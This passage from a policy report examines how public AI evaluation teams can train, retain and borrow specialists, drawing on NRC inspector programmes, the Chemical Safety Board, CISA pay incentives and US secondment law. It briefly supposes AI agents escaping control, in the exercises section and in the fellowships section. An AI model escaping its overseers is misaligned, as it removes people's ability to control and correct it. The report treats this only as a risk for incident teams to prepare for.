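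Resident inspectors have a more flexible scheme, with only four compulsory courses. NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) lists the tasks that trainees must be able to do. When trainees think they can do a task alone, they ask a mentor to watch. The mentor records "met standards" or "not ready yet", with reasons. A manager checks that trainees are ready before they move to a power station. At the end, trainees work through simulated cases, which they receive 30 to 45 days ahead, in front of at least three assessors. The assessors judge them separately before conferring.

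The flexible scheme suits AI teams better because their recruits' experience varies widely. A recruit with four years of testing models at a company might pass most of the tasks in a month, while a police forensic analyst would need longer on the models and hardly any time on evidence. A team could sign people off for one type of test at a time. The schedule below is one untested way to fit this into a two-year appointment.

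| Time in post | Training | What the recruit may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | course; repeats an old evaluation | nothing that leaves the team |
| Months 2 to 6 | works on real evaluations with a mentor | run an existing test, which a colleague then checks |
| Months 7 to 12 | joins an incident or a reconstructed one | report results for one type of test; act as second on call |
| Month 12 onwards | simulated case before three assessors | lead an evaluation or an investigation |

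Sign-off is of little use if nobody can find the record. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) checked 148 staff whose jobs required specific qualifications. The auditors found records for 85 in the agency's main systems, and managers produced 15 more. Another 41 were still in training, and nobody could produce records for the remaining seven. When headquarters staff helped with a regional inspection, the regional office confirmed their qualifications by email, phone or word of mouth. The NRC agreed in January 2026 to set up a central system, according to the Office of the Inspector General. An AI team of thirty needs only a spreadsheet and someone to keep it up to date, but it needs both before it borrows people in a hurry.

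The audit didn't measure whether qualified inspectors are better at finding faults. In a later review, some power station operators told the auditors that inspectors judged the same cybersecurity controls differently, so the training hasn't made inspectors' judgments consistent.

The NRC also had fewer newcomers to train in 2025. Staff told an NRC meeting that June that the agency was under a hiring freeze with few exceptions, expected to lose about 10.8% of its workforce that fiscal year, and had hired 105 people, about 172 fewer than in 2024. Its measure of fully qualified inspectors fell to yellow, the middle of three ratings. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) attributes the drop to the government shutdown and expects the measure to recover. The 38% cut in routine inspection hours announced in NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies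 in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) may be a more lasting problem, because trainees will have fewer real inspections to learn from.

### Exercises

The cheapest exercise is a tabletop, in which people talk through an invented emergency. Brennen describes a 60-minute one that In-Q-Tel has designed for AI failures, in which each participant plays a role. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes (AI-made fake videos) just as officials are relying on it to judge a video that could have grave geopolitical consequences. The players have to decide what to do with the tool and whom to tell.

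This tests whether people know who makes the decisions, which is often the first thing to go wrong, but not whether anyone can find the fault. Brennen's choice of an accident over an attack is also sensible, because 95% of the incidents were unintentional in an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021. Those cases predate AI agents that can hack, so a team today would also want a scenario about an escaped agent.

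Simulated operations centres go further by giving people evidence to investigate. *EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) simulates a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks, for university students. Analysts in these centres spend much of their time working out which alerts are real, so EduSOC generates a stream of invented alerts with matching logs. Students can question five simulated colleagues, who cover triage, local IT, the network, user accounts and the overall incident. The program sets what each colleague knows, and a language model only puts it into words. The model is instructed not to reveal whether an alert is genuine.

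Fifty students from three courses worked in small groups for about 90 minutes. They answered the same ten multiple-choice questions before and after, and rated their own ability on a five-point scale.

| Students | Number | Knowledge out of 10, before and after | Confidence out of 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management undergraduates | 11 | 7.18, 7.27 | 3.02, 3.64 |
| Security postgraduates | 19 | 6.00, 7.95 | 3.29, 3.56 |
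| IT and management undergraduates | 20 | 6.60, 6.90 | 3.14, 3.51 |
| All | 50 | 6.50, 7.38 | 3.17, 3.56 |

Knowledge rose by 0.88 points (95% interval 0.31 to 1.45), but nearly all of the gain came from the postgraduates. The management students showed almost no measurable gain in knowledge but gained the most confidence. That is worrying for an emergency team, where somebody who wrongly thinks they can handle an incident may not call for help. The postgraduates had the lowest scores beforehand, which is odd for the group with the most security training and makes the test look doubtful.

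The study had no comparison group, so an ordinary 90-minute class might have done as well, and some students may have improved because they had seen the questions before. Higgins and colleagues didn't test anyone again later. The exercise also covered only the early decisions about which alerts matter, not containing an attack or repairing the damage. Nobody was tired, no minister was waiting and no system was at risk, so the exercise can't show how well people would perform on the first night of a real incident, let alone in the second week.

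The technique is still promising for AI teams, because a model could play the developer's lawyer, the hacked company and the press office at almost no cost. Some students complained that the AI colleagues were vague or inconsistent, so a team would have to test the AI roles before an exercise. The team should also score what people do, such as how long they take to secure the logs, and not how confident they feel. Outside reservists could join the same sessions.

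### Keeping up with new models

NRC reactor inspectors have to refresh their qualifications every three years. That interval would be too long for UK AISI, which would test about 45 models in that time at its recent rate. The NRC also considers whether inspectors need new training whenever it changes its inspection programme, and everyone who will use a changed procedure must complete any required training. This practice is worth copying, and an AI team could review its training needs whenever a model defeats an existing test or agents can do something new.

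Offering training doesn't ensure that people take it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the agency has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, eight of whom have less than a year's experience. They stay qualified by doing one cybersecurity inspection every three years and attending an annual meeting, but nobody records attendance. The agency also invites about 80 people to a forum after each inspection to discuss the findings. Many are away on other inspections, and only four inspectors who weren't required to attend came to the forum the auditors observed. The agency's contractor was supposed to give training every quarter, but because of scheduling problems the NRC never requested the sessions.

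In the earlier survey of NRC staff, 67% said they relied on themselves to remember refresher training, and 25% got no reminder. Only about a quarter of those invited replied, so the exact figures may be off.

An AI team of thirty could hold a one-hour review after each evaluation, where the testers show what the new model did that the old tests missed. At 15 evaluations a year, this would take 450 hours of staff time, about a quarter of one full-time job. The review has to be part of the schedule, and somebody should record it for colleagues working on an incident.

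### Fellowships and courses for officials

Plenty of people want to work in this field. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants, over ten times as many as the EIS had for its class of 2026. That fellowship trains people to write policy proposals, so it produces more advisers than testers. The Astra Fellowship, which the American non-profit Constellation is relaunching, is closer to what evaluation teams need because it prepares people for AI safety research. Either could shorten induction, but neither gives people practice with confidential models or government evidence, so a team would still need mentors to teach that work.

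UK AISI has also helped train officials who won't run tests themselves. Peter Wallich, who used to work there, developed a course with a colleague on what advanced AI can do, and it has reached over 400 civil servants (GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). How much they learned is unknown, but officials who already know what an agent is will need a shorter briefing if one escapes, which saves the specialists' time.

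### When only one person has the skill

In a small team, often only one person has a given skill. Suppose a team needs ten skills, each held by a different specialist, and a fifth of its staff leave every year. If departures are independent, the team has an 89% chance of losing at least one skill within a year. If two people hold each skill, the chance of losing a given skill falls to 4%, and the chance of losing at least one of the ten falls to 34%.

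The NRC's inspector general warned in 2021 that the agency had too few inspectors qualified to check how licence holders keep track of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Qualifying could take over two years, and the agency had no quicker route if it suddenly needed more inspectors. In 2023 the same office reported that resident inspectors in one region had inspected spent fuel stores without the proper qualification. An NRC working group (2021) had already proposed a "partial qualification", which would give inspectors qualified on reactors only the extra training they need for these stores.

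Cross-training reduces depth in each specialty. The agency's 24 cybersecurity inspectors also inspect electrical systems, digital controls and fire protection, so it can nearly always find somebody to send. But from 2026 it will do 19 cybersecurity inspections a year instead of 27, with two inspectors on each. Each inspector will then average 1.6 a year, down from 2.25, with only about 35 hours on site each time. If half as many people held the qualification, they would each do over three a year and probably be better at it, but they would be harder to replace. The agency fills the gap in expertise with contractors, and the auditors found that the contractors' knowledge isn't passed on to the inspectors effectively.

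The auditors nonetheless judged the programme fundamentally sound, so generalist inspectors with expert support can be good enough for planned inspections. Relying on that support is riskier during an incident, because the expert may be unavailable when the team needs a decision.

Cross-training also takes time from everybody's main job. If all thirty people in a team spent half a day a week on a second skill, it would take up as much time as three full-time staff work. A less time-consuming plan is to list the skills that only one person has and train a stand-in for the part that can't wait. An engineer can learn in a few days how to preserve logs and keep a chain of custody, and the forensic analyst can interpret the logs later. It is much harder to teach an engineer to judge whether a pathogen recipe would work, so for that the team needs a second biologist or an outside one who has agreed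 to be called during an incident. The simplest way to check a stand-in is to let them do the job while the expert is on holiday and can't be reached.

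## Why specialists leave and what keeps them

A team with a backup for every urgent skill can get through a resignation, but finding, vetting and training a replacement can take most of a year. Preventing some departures is usually cheaper. However, the vacancy looks the same whether a specialist left because of a better salary elsewhere, exhaustion, a blocked career, lost faith in the work or the end of a fixed term, and a pay rise helps with only some of these.

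### What departure records leave out

Official records rarely show why people left. MeriTalk reports that 352,285 people left the US government in 2025, including more than 17,000 who worked in IT management or telecommunications. Of those 17,000, the government laid off only 435, while another 8,910 accepted deferred resignation, an offer to quit that came with a warning that their jobs might not be safe. But many former staff say they did not leave voluntarily, according to Defense One (2026), and blame toxic workplaces or threats.

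The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps was vulnerable to this. The department planned a team of 50 to find uses for AI in work such as cybersecurity and the fight against fentanyl trafficking, and had just made its first ten hires in June 2024 (Axios, *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members*, 2024). Its recruits had served well under a year when the resignation offer arrived in January 2025. It is unclear how many stayed.

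Turnover rates are also unreliable in small teams. If each member of a team of thirty has a 10% chance of leaving in a year, and they decide independently, the team loses three people in an average year, but nobody in 4% of years and six or more in 7%. If turnover doubles, that could easily be chance, so a manager has to ask the people who left why they did. There is no turnover figure for CAISSI, because the Associated Press mentions departures without counting them.

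### Leadership and purpose

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says that officials acted after realising where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, resigned after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, notes that nobody gave a reason. The director of NIST then took over as acting head.

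The centre's work changed as well. In May the Commerce Department removed from its website a description of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer reports that the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decisions to block two Anthropic models and delay one of OpenAI's. By November, officials had asked staff to report informally to the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press.

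These changes could easily drive people out. Someone who gives up a much larger salary to test AI systems probably does so because they expect the results to matter, and a researcher who can't publish has less to show a future employer. But there is no direct evidence that anyone left CAISSI for these reasons. In July, after both the removal and the publication ban, Transformer still described the centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It identified Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety.

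Working close to political leaders isn't necessarily bad for staff. Critics of the new arrangement told AP that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry, while others thought it could bring prominence and money. UK AISI has moved even closer to the centre of government, and its staff can see their findings used. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in their latest models, and CAISSI with none. The comparison is rough, because UK AISI has more than three times the staff and CAISSI may report some findings privately.

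Senior staff changes at Britain's AI Security Institute look more orderly. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. A former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became interim director in September 2025, and the institute advertised the director's post in June 2026. By the end of November 2026 it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

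The institute also moved to the Cabinet Office in July, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department on his first day in office, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. This is plausible, because a reorganisation takes up managers' time and unsettles decisions about contracts and promotions. It won't be clear whether the institute has lost staff over the move until its next headcount.

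### Exhaustion

The best-known research on burnout in a comparable job comes from security operations centres. For *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues spent six months observing a company's centre using anthropological methods. They built an explanation of burnout from their field notes and checked it against notes from a second centre, at a university.

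The explanation is a loop of four factors, which Microsoft's advice to such centres lists as skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. Managers give little freedom to analysts whose skills they doubt. Without that freedom, analysts follow the same procedures every day and never have to work out a new approach. They learn little, so their skills stay weak and managers still don't trust them. The loop can also run the other way, since an analyst who solves a hard problem will probably be given another.

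Observers who spend months with a team can see things that a questionnaire would miss, such as who gets the interesting work. The explanation fits both centres, but two is a small sample, and the fit doesn't show how many people left for that reason. Microsoft's remedies, which aim to reverse the loop, are untested advice.

Surveys cover more people but measure thoughts of leaving rather than actual departures. *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (2025), which reports on a workshop of academics and industry experts, cites a figure that nearly 46% of cybersecurity leaders were thinking about leaving. Many more people consider leaving than actually leave, and leaders' jobs differ from analysts'.

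An AI team could accidentally set off this loop. Recruits waiting for clearance can run other people's tests but can't see what the results are for, and if AI tools take over triage, juniors lose the first task on which they could earn trust. A team might prevent this with little effort by giving each recruit one small problem of their own in the first few months, such as finding out why an old test no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

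Senior staff have the opposite problem, because every difficult case goes to them. Google's cap on on-call time limits interruptions but not the long investigations that follow. In the earlier example, dividing 18 incidents a year among three crews of four would give each responder six incidents, or 18 weeks of investigation a year. Limiting each person to four incidents would require 18 responders instead of 12. A smaller team can't afford that, so its director would have to turn down some investigations or hand them to someone else.

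### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at industrial sites, had about thirty staff in 2022, roughly as many as a small AI team. It lost 19% of its staff in the 2019 fiscal year, 18% in 2020 and 29% in 2021, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Capabilities* (2022). The EPA itself lost an average of 7% a year.

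The board lost only 21 people in three years, but at the EPA's rate it would have lost about seven, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. The figures include three presidentially appointed board members who left in 2020. Without them, that year's rate would have been about 10%.

Unfinished investigations rose from 6 in 2019 to 17 in 2022, when the agency had 12 investigators. An investigation took 22 months on average. Staff said newcomers found it hard to take over a report midway, so a departure delayed a case by more than the time it took to hire a replacement. The board stopped issuing interim factual updates, which had let companies start fixing hazards before the final report. It sent nobody to a new accident between October 2021 and June 2022.

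The agency had also lost investigators during the first Trump administration, which proposed abolishing it. Their number fell from 20 to 12, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Loss of Investigators Slows Key Federal Chemical Safety Agency*. Safety+Health reported that an earlier audit put average investigator turnover at 15%, though the then chairman disputed the calculation.

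The recovery makes it doubtful that a lack of investigators caused the whole backlog. By July 2023 the board had 17 investigators, about 40% more than before, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB’s Fiscal Year 2024 Top Management Challenges* (2023), yet it closed 12 old cases in a year, four times its usual three. Some of those cases must have been nearly finished already, and the board got through them partly by sending investigators to only two new accidents since January 2022. But senior leaders had also slowed the work by repeatedly changing the requirements for reports, which added 18 months of revision to some of them.

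Staff said much the same. The inspector general surveyed all 33 of the board's employees in the summer of 2022, and 30 replied. Fifteen named leadership in answer to an open question about what most needed fixing, and five named staffing or recruitment. Twenty were satisfied with their jobs, and 24 said the best thing about working there was their colleagues or the mission. Fourteen (47%) said they didn't expect to be there in two years or weren't sure, almost the same as the share of cybersecurity leaders thinking of leaving. Only four of the board's professional staff left in the following fiscal year.

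The survey is limited as evidence of why people left because it reached only those who had stayed, whose complaints may have been different. Pay also wasn't among the multiple-choice answers, so staff who cared most about it had to choose "other". However, the auditors heard separately that the board struggled to keep investigators in its lower-graded posts, which suggests that pay or promotion mattered to some.

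Disputes among the leaders and unclear procedures first slowed the work, then people left, and the remaining staff inherited half-finished cases. An AI team should lose fewer people in the middle of an investigation, since its investigations should take weeks rather than years. It can further limit the damage from departures by having a second person follow each investigation closely enough to finish it.

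### Paying people to stay

The American cybersecurity agency CISA has tried to keep specialists by paying them more. In 2015, its predecessor created a retention incentive for specialists who were likely to leave for better-paid jobs. The incentive added between 10% and 25% to their salaries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA spent $138 million on it between 2020 and 2024.

In September 2025 the department's inspector general reported that CISA had designed and run the scheme badly. The agency had widened the eligibility rules without writing detailed procedures, and no single office managed the payments. Smalley reports in *DHS inspector general* that the agency kept no records of who had received what, so the auditors couldn't break down all the spending. They found 240 recipients in support offices whose work wasn't directly related to cybersecurity, and MeriTalk reports another 132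 in jobs that senior staff said needed no unique qualifications. The auditors found $1.4 million in improper back pay to 348 people.

By then the scheme covered nearly half of the agency's staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). A payment that so many people receive works much like a general pay rise. Extending it was understandable, because a manager who pays one analyst $23,000 more than a colleague has to explain why. Some employees also told Cybersecurity Dive that people who write strategy or warn the public about ransomware need real technical knowledge, even if they never work with malicious code. Others thought people with no connection to cybersecurity had abused the scheme.

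The inspector general checked whether CISA followed the rules but did not test whether the money kept people from leaving. Several employees said the money was a big part of why they had stayed. Their accounts are useful evidence, though people who stand to lose a payment have reason to stress its importance.

Retention pay is more likely to be worth its cost when a team limits it to the staff who are hardest to replace. Suppose a team of thirty gives everyone a retention incentive of $23,000 a year, the middle of the range that auditors found at CISA, at a total cost of $690,000. If this cuts annual departures from 20% to 10% of staff, it keeps three people, at $230,000 each. If the team instead pays only the ten people whose skills are hardest to replace, and their leaving rate falls from 30% to 15%, it keeps one or two of them a year, at about $153,000 each. The Institute for Progress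 estimates that losing a senior specialist costs at least $175,000, because the replacement spends six months learning on full pay. With these invented leaving rates, paying only the ten specialists saves more than it costs, while paying everyone probably doesn't, unless the positions would also stay vacant for a while.

CISA responded to the audit by abolishing the scheme. It planned to stop payments to non-cyber staff in April 2026 and to everyone else by 30 September. It would rely instead on the department's skill-based pay system, which had filled few jobs in its first years. Staff would have to compete for places in that system, and one insider told Cybersecurity Dive that over 70% of the Cybersecurity Division received the old payments. CISA was therefore due to cut the pay of many existing staff in the same summer that it tried to hire several hundred people. Fixing the records and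 the eligibility rules would have been less risky.

An AI team can avoid most of this trouble by deciding who qualifies for payments before it makes any. It could list the skills that only one or two people have, record the reason for each payment and review the list every year. Someone will still resent being left off the list. Payments also can't replace promotion, because if they keep senior staff in place, the specialists below them wait longer for a vacancy.

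### Research time, computing and legal independence

When every week goes to the next release, specialists probably miss time for their own research more than any other benefit. Research time should also help counter the burnout loop, because it gives people varied problems and room to grow. For a team of thirty, one day a week adds up to the work of six full-time staff, which costs $2.1 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, or three times the general retention payment. In return, the team gains new tests and tools, as well as some slack, because people can postpone their research during a surge. But research time will only help keep people if managers give the postponed days back afterwards.

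Researchers also need computing power and access to models. If CAISSI spent a fifth of its budget on computing, it could afford about 23 senior specialists instead of 28, but those 23 might well be happier and more productive. Access to unreleased models is harder to guarantee, but it may be a public team's strongest attraction, since employees of one AI company can rarely examine a rival's systems.

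Legal independence appeals to people who saw what happened to Burns. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISSI into law, FedScoop reported. Transformer argues that the bill would help insulate the centre from political influence and that the stability might attract more talent. The Chemical Safety Board already has more protection than the bill's supporters are asking for. Congress created it as an independent agency, and a president can dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

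The board's staff left despite its legal protection, which did not fix poor management or fill empty seats and in some ways made a bad chairperson harder to remove. In Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*, auditors warn that only two of five seats are now filled, by members whose terms both end in February. A law can probably stop a government from sacking a director after four days, if it says so explicitly, and can make it harder to close a team quietly. Specialists deciding whether to stay will care at least as much about whether they can publish and whether their director is any good.

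### The dispute over tours of duty

Some governments now ask people to serve for a couple of years instead of trying to keep them for long. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wants CAISSI to recruit this way. The argument for doing so is strong, because a team that insisted on permanent staff might not get the best researchers. Recent arrivals from industry also know how current models behave, which a civil servant of ten years may not.

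The largest current trial is the US Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025 to bring 1,000 early-career technologists into federal agencies for two years. Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government* reports that Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, presented it as a way to depend less on contractors and consultants and keep talent "resident in government long-term". But the same article says many recruits will probably move to private companies at the end. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* explains that they can choose to stay or leave after two years.

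Ten Tech Force engineers had started work by May 2026, about 60 by June and about 500 by November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. At the pace since June, the programme would reach 1,000 around May 2027, when the first arrivals will have served half their terms. If everyone then left after two years, it would need 500 new recruits a year to stay at 1,000, about as many as it recruited in its first year with a great deal of political support.

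There is interest in such schemes. The US Digital Corps, an older fellowship for technologists, graduated its largest class yet in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The question for a small specialist team is how much useful work each tour produces.

As in the on-call example, a specialist who takes six months to learn the job and leaves after two years spends a quarter of their paid time learning. The same would be true of UK AISI's 24-month appointments unless the institute extends them, and for the 18-month contracts it offered in 2024 the share would be a third. The table shows how the average length of stay affects a team of thirty.

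| Average stay | New recruits a year | Share of paid time spent learning | People ready to work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 15 | 25% | 22 or 23 |
| 3 years | 10 | 17% | 25 |
| 4 years | 7 or 8 | 13% | 26 |
| 5 years | 6 | 10% | 27 |

If each recruit also takes up one day a week of a mentor's time for the first six months, two-year tours use up another one and a half full-time jobs, which brings the total to nine out of thirty. Most of the gain from longer stays comes from the first extension. If half the staff renewed once for another two years, the average stay would rise to three years and the team would gain two or three working specialists without extra hiring.

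The six months is an average, and the time varies widely. An engineer who has spent years testing models at a company might be useful within a month, which is only about 4% of a two-year tour. Tours therefore suit experienced people much better than the early-career recruits that Tech Force mostly seeks. Career staff suit jobs that depend mostly on knowledge gained inside government, such as handling evidence or dealing with the intelligence agencies.

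Short tours also make a team lose knowledge, such as why it dropped a test in 2025 or what a company promised after its last incident, because written records never cover everything. At the Chemical Safety Board, 18 of the 30 survey respondents had worked there for less than four years, and staff complained that new colleagues didn't know the agency's processes. A 22-month investigation there would take up almost an entire tour. A three-week AI investigation fits easily within a tour, but an agreement with a developer, or a series of tests that compares models over several years, does not.

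Recruiting specialists for fixed terms could also make a team dependent on industry. Tech Force's partners include OpenAI, xAI, Google and Palantir. They supply training, nominate their own employees for temporary service and will eventually, in the government's words, "create paths for Tech Force alumni into the private sector", according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. That may be harmless for an engineer who modernises a benefits website. If CAISSI recruited in the same way, its staff would be evaluating models from companies they hoped to work for next, and they might soften a finding without meaning to. Permanent civil servants can also leave for industry, but they don't all know from the start when they will have to go.

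The administration has handled this risk inconsistently, removing Burns for having worked at one AI company while inviting several others to lend it staff. Excluding everyone with industry experience would rule out most qualified people, so it seems better to control what they work on. A team could keep recruits off their former employer's models for a year and ask them to disclose any job talks with a company whose systems they test. Even the one-year restriction will sometimes leave nobody available to lead a cyber evaluation if only three people in a team of thirty can do so.

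Short terms don't have to make people leave a field. Most graduates of the Epidemic Intelligence Service stay in public health after their two years, where they can find jobs. An AI evaluator finishing a tour in London or Washington can choose among many companies but only a handful of public teams, most of them small. Creating public jobs for people with this experience, for instance at regulators and cybersecurity agencies, would do more to keep them in public service than a longer contract.

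In the meantime, a team can make tours less disruptive by staggering their end dates and giving its few permanent posts to the people who maintain its agreements and records. It should also decide early whom it wants to keep, because someone on a 24-month contract who hasn't heard by month 18 whether they can stay will probably be interviewing elsewhere.

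## Borrowing staff in an emergency: how secondment works

Even a team that keeps its specialists can have too few of them when two incidents overlap. It can borrow someone from a university, a company or another agency for a few weeks, but if the secondment is arranged ad hoc, that person has to go through most of the stages a new employee does while the incident is under way.

The fullest account of how this would work in the United States is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025), which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote with Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. It draws on interviews with officials and outside experts and on federal hiring law. For each legal route, it covers whom an agency can hire, how, how fast, who pays, what work the hires can do, and what outside interests they can have.

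They considered only US citizens. They also didn't time any real secondments, so their figures on speed are informed opinion, mostly about hiring in ordinary times. They want the government to set up a standing reserve, which gives them a reason to emphasize the faults of the present routes, but most of those faults follow directly from the wording of the rules.

### Finding someone and getting them released

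Nobody keeps a complete list of people to call in an emergency. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the government has no full database even of its own cleared AI security specialists, and companies are reluctant to say who works on what because that would reveal their research plans. Hiring managers often can't judge technical candidates, and several agencies may try to get the same few people at once.

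A small team has an advantage in finding candidates because its staff know the field. CAISSI had just over 20 staff in late 2025, and one of them could probably name five good candidates in an hour, so finding somebody should take a day or two. The team is more likely to fail by spending a week recruiting someone who turns out to be ineligible, so the first phone call should cover citizenship, existing clearance, employer and shareholdings.

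The home employer then has to agree to release the person, which could take an afternoon or never happen. One academic told the researchers that universities can be hard to persuade even in ordinary times with plenty of notice. The American programme for rotating cyber staff between agencies sent only eight people, and many applicants lacked their own agency's approval. An emergency may make managers more willing to lend a specialist, but it also makes the specialist more valuable to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed incidents within about a month of each other in the summer of 2026, so each had reason to keep its security staff.

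Under the most common American arrangement, an employer that has signed an agreement to lend someone can still end the assignment at any time. The government recommends 30 days' notice where possible, which is longer than a three-week investigation.

By contrast, a company whose model caused the incident has a motive to lend staff, because taking part in the government's response could limit the damage to its reputation. The quickest offer may therefore come from the lender with the biggest conflict of interest.

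### Three legal routes into a US agency

An outsider needs a legal basis to work inside an agency. O'Brien and colleagues identify three routes that avoid the examinations and rankings of ordinary federal hiring.

| Route | Who can come | Main limit | Who pays | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | excludes for-profit companies and independent researchers | negotiable, and the home employer can pay everything | two years, renewable once |
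| Expert or consultant appointment | anyone | excludes work that regular employees do | the agency, up to about $163,000 a year, or the home employer if the person waives government pay | no limit for people who work only when needed |
| Schedule A appointment | usually anyone, depending on the category | no cost sharing | the agency | 60 days a year for a critical need |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. OpenAI's position is unclear because it has both a non-profit and a for-profit part. The Act covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as well as Redwood Research and the university laboratories. This is a small but useful pool for an evaluation team. Candidates must have worked for the organization lending them for at least 90 days.

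An agency has to certify that a non-profit is eligible, and can do so only when it has a particular person to bring in. The certification is permanent and may hold across the government, so a team could arrange one ordinary assignment with each useful organisation in a quiet year and skip this step later. It would still have to negotiate an agreement each time. Lawyers on both sides might finish in days, but several new agreements at once could take two weeks or more.

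Expert appointments are open to company staff, but agencies can't use them for regular employees' work or to cover staff shortages. Both limits are a serious problem for borrowing evaluators, because reproducing an incident is largely evaluation, which CAISSI's regular staff do all year, and a team borrows people because it is short of staff. A lawyer might approve a job that requires a skill the team lacks, such as recovering data from a hacked server. One person has to write that job description and another has to review it, because inspectors general check. Agencies also have little practice with this route. The Federal Trade Commission had only nine unpaid experts in the 2021 fiscal year.

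Schedule A lists categories of jobs that agencies can fill without the usual examinations. The most useful category for an emergency covers a "critical hiring need" and allows a 30-day appointment, which the agency can extend once by another 30 days. Borrowed staff can do the same work as regular employees. The process has few required steps, so the researchers think an agency could conceivably complete it in days or a couple of weeks. Sixty days in a year is enough for two three-week incidents, with 18 days left for training. A separate category for university teachers allows 130 working days a year.

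Under Schedule A, the government has to pay the salary, but this drawback hardly matters in an emergency. Three weeks' salary at the top of the federal scale is about $9,400, which is worth paying to avoid a long negotiation over who pays. The cost would matter for a posting of a year or more.

The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that advises agencies on recruitment, estimates that hiring under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act usually takes three to six months from the first paperwork to the start date, and sometimes a year. It thinks Schedule A hiring takes about as long, and it gives no average for expert appointments. These estimates are based on routine, unhurried cases, so they probably overstate the delay in a crisis. But if a borrowed specialist did take three months to arrive, a three-week investigation would have ended ten weeks earlier.

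### Vetting, accounts and briefing

The specialist may also need a security clearance. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a Secret clearance generally takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Agencies can save several months by granting an interim clearance after a first check of the paperwork, and one interviewee said the Defense Department had cut the wait to days or weeks. But some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

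Even people who already hold a clearance can wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it. Staff of federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND are probably the best people to borrow, since many of them have clearances and already work with government sponsors. Marijuana use in the past year can also rule a candidate out, even where state law allows it.

Non-citizens can't get a full clearance, which rules out many potential staff in this field for classified work. American universities awarded 59% of their AI-related doctorates to non-citizens in 2022. A team that borrows staff quickly should therefore give them unclassified work, as it would a recruit who is waiting for clearance.

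Badges, computers and accounts normally take a few weeks to arrange. The usual failure is that a highly paid expert arrives and can't work without a login. A team can avoid much of this delay by keeping a few laptops ready and storing evidence where it can give an outsider access to a single case.

The briefing must be shorter than a new recruit's four-week course. It might take a day and cover who commands the incident, how to preserve evidence, what the specialist may tell their employer, and what the team has already ruled out. Former officials warned O'Brien and colleagues that civilian experts from different institutions are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge. The investigation's technical lead, who has the least time to spare, will usually give the briefing.

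People on the first two routes can lead a project but can't supervise federal employees, and outside experts can't make final policy decisions or join the agency's chain of command. A borrowed researcher could reasonably direct the technical analysis, but the incident commander should be a permanent member of the team.

### Why borrowing from AI companies is harder

AI companies pay their specialists partly in shares, commonly through restricted stock units, which are promises of shares delivered in instalments over several years. US criminal law bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. According to government ethics advice, the potential conflict begins when the company makes the award, before any shares arrive. A permanent recruit might give up the shares,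 but few people would do that for three weeks' work.

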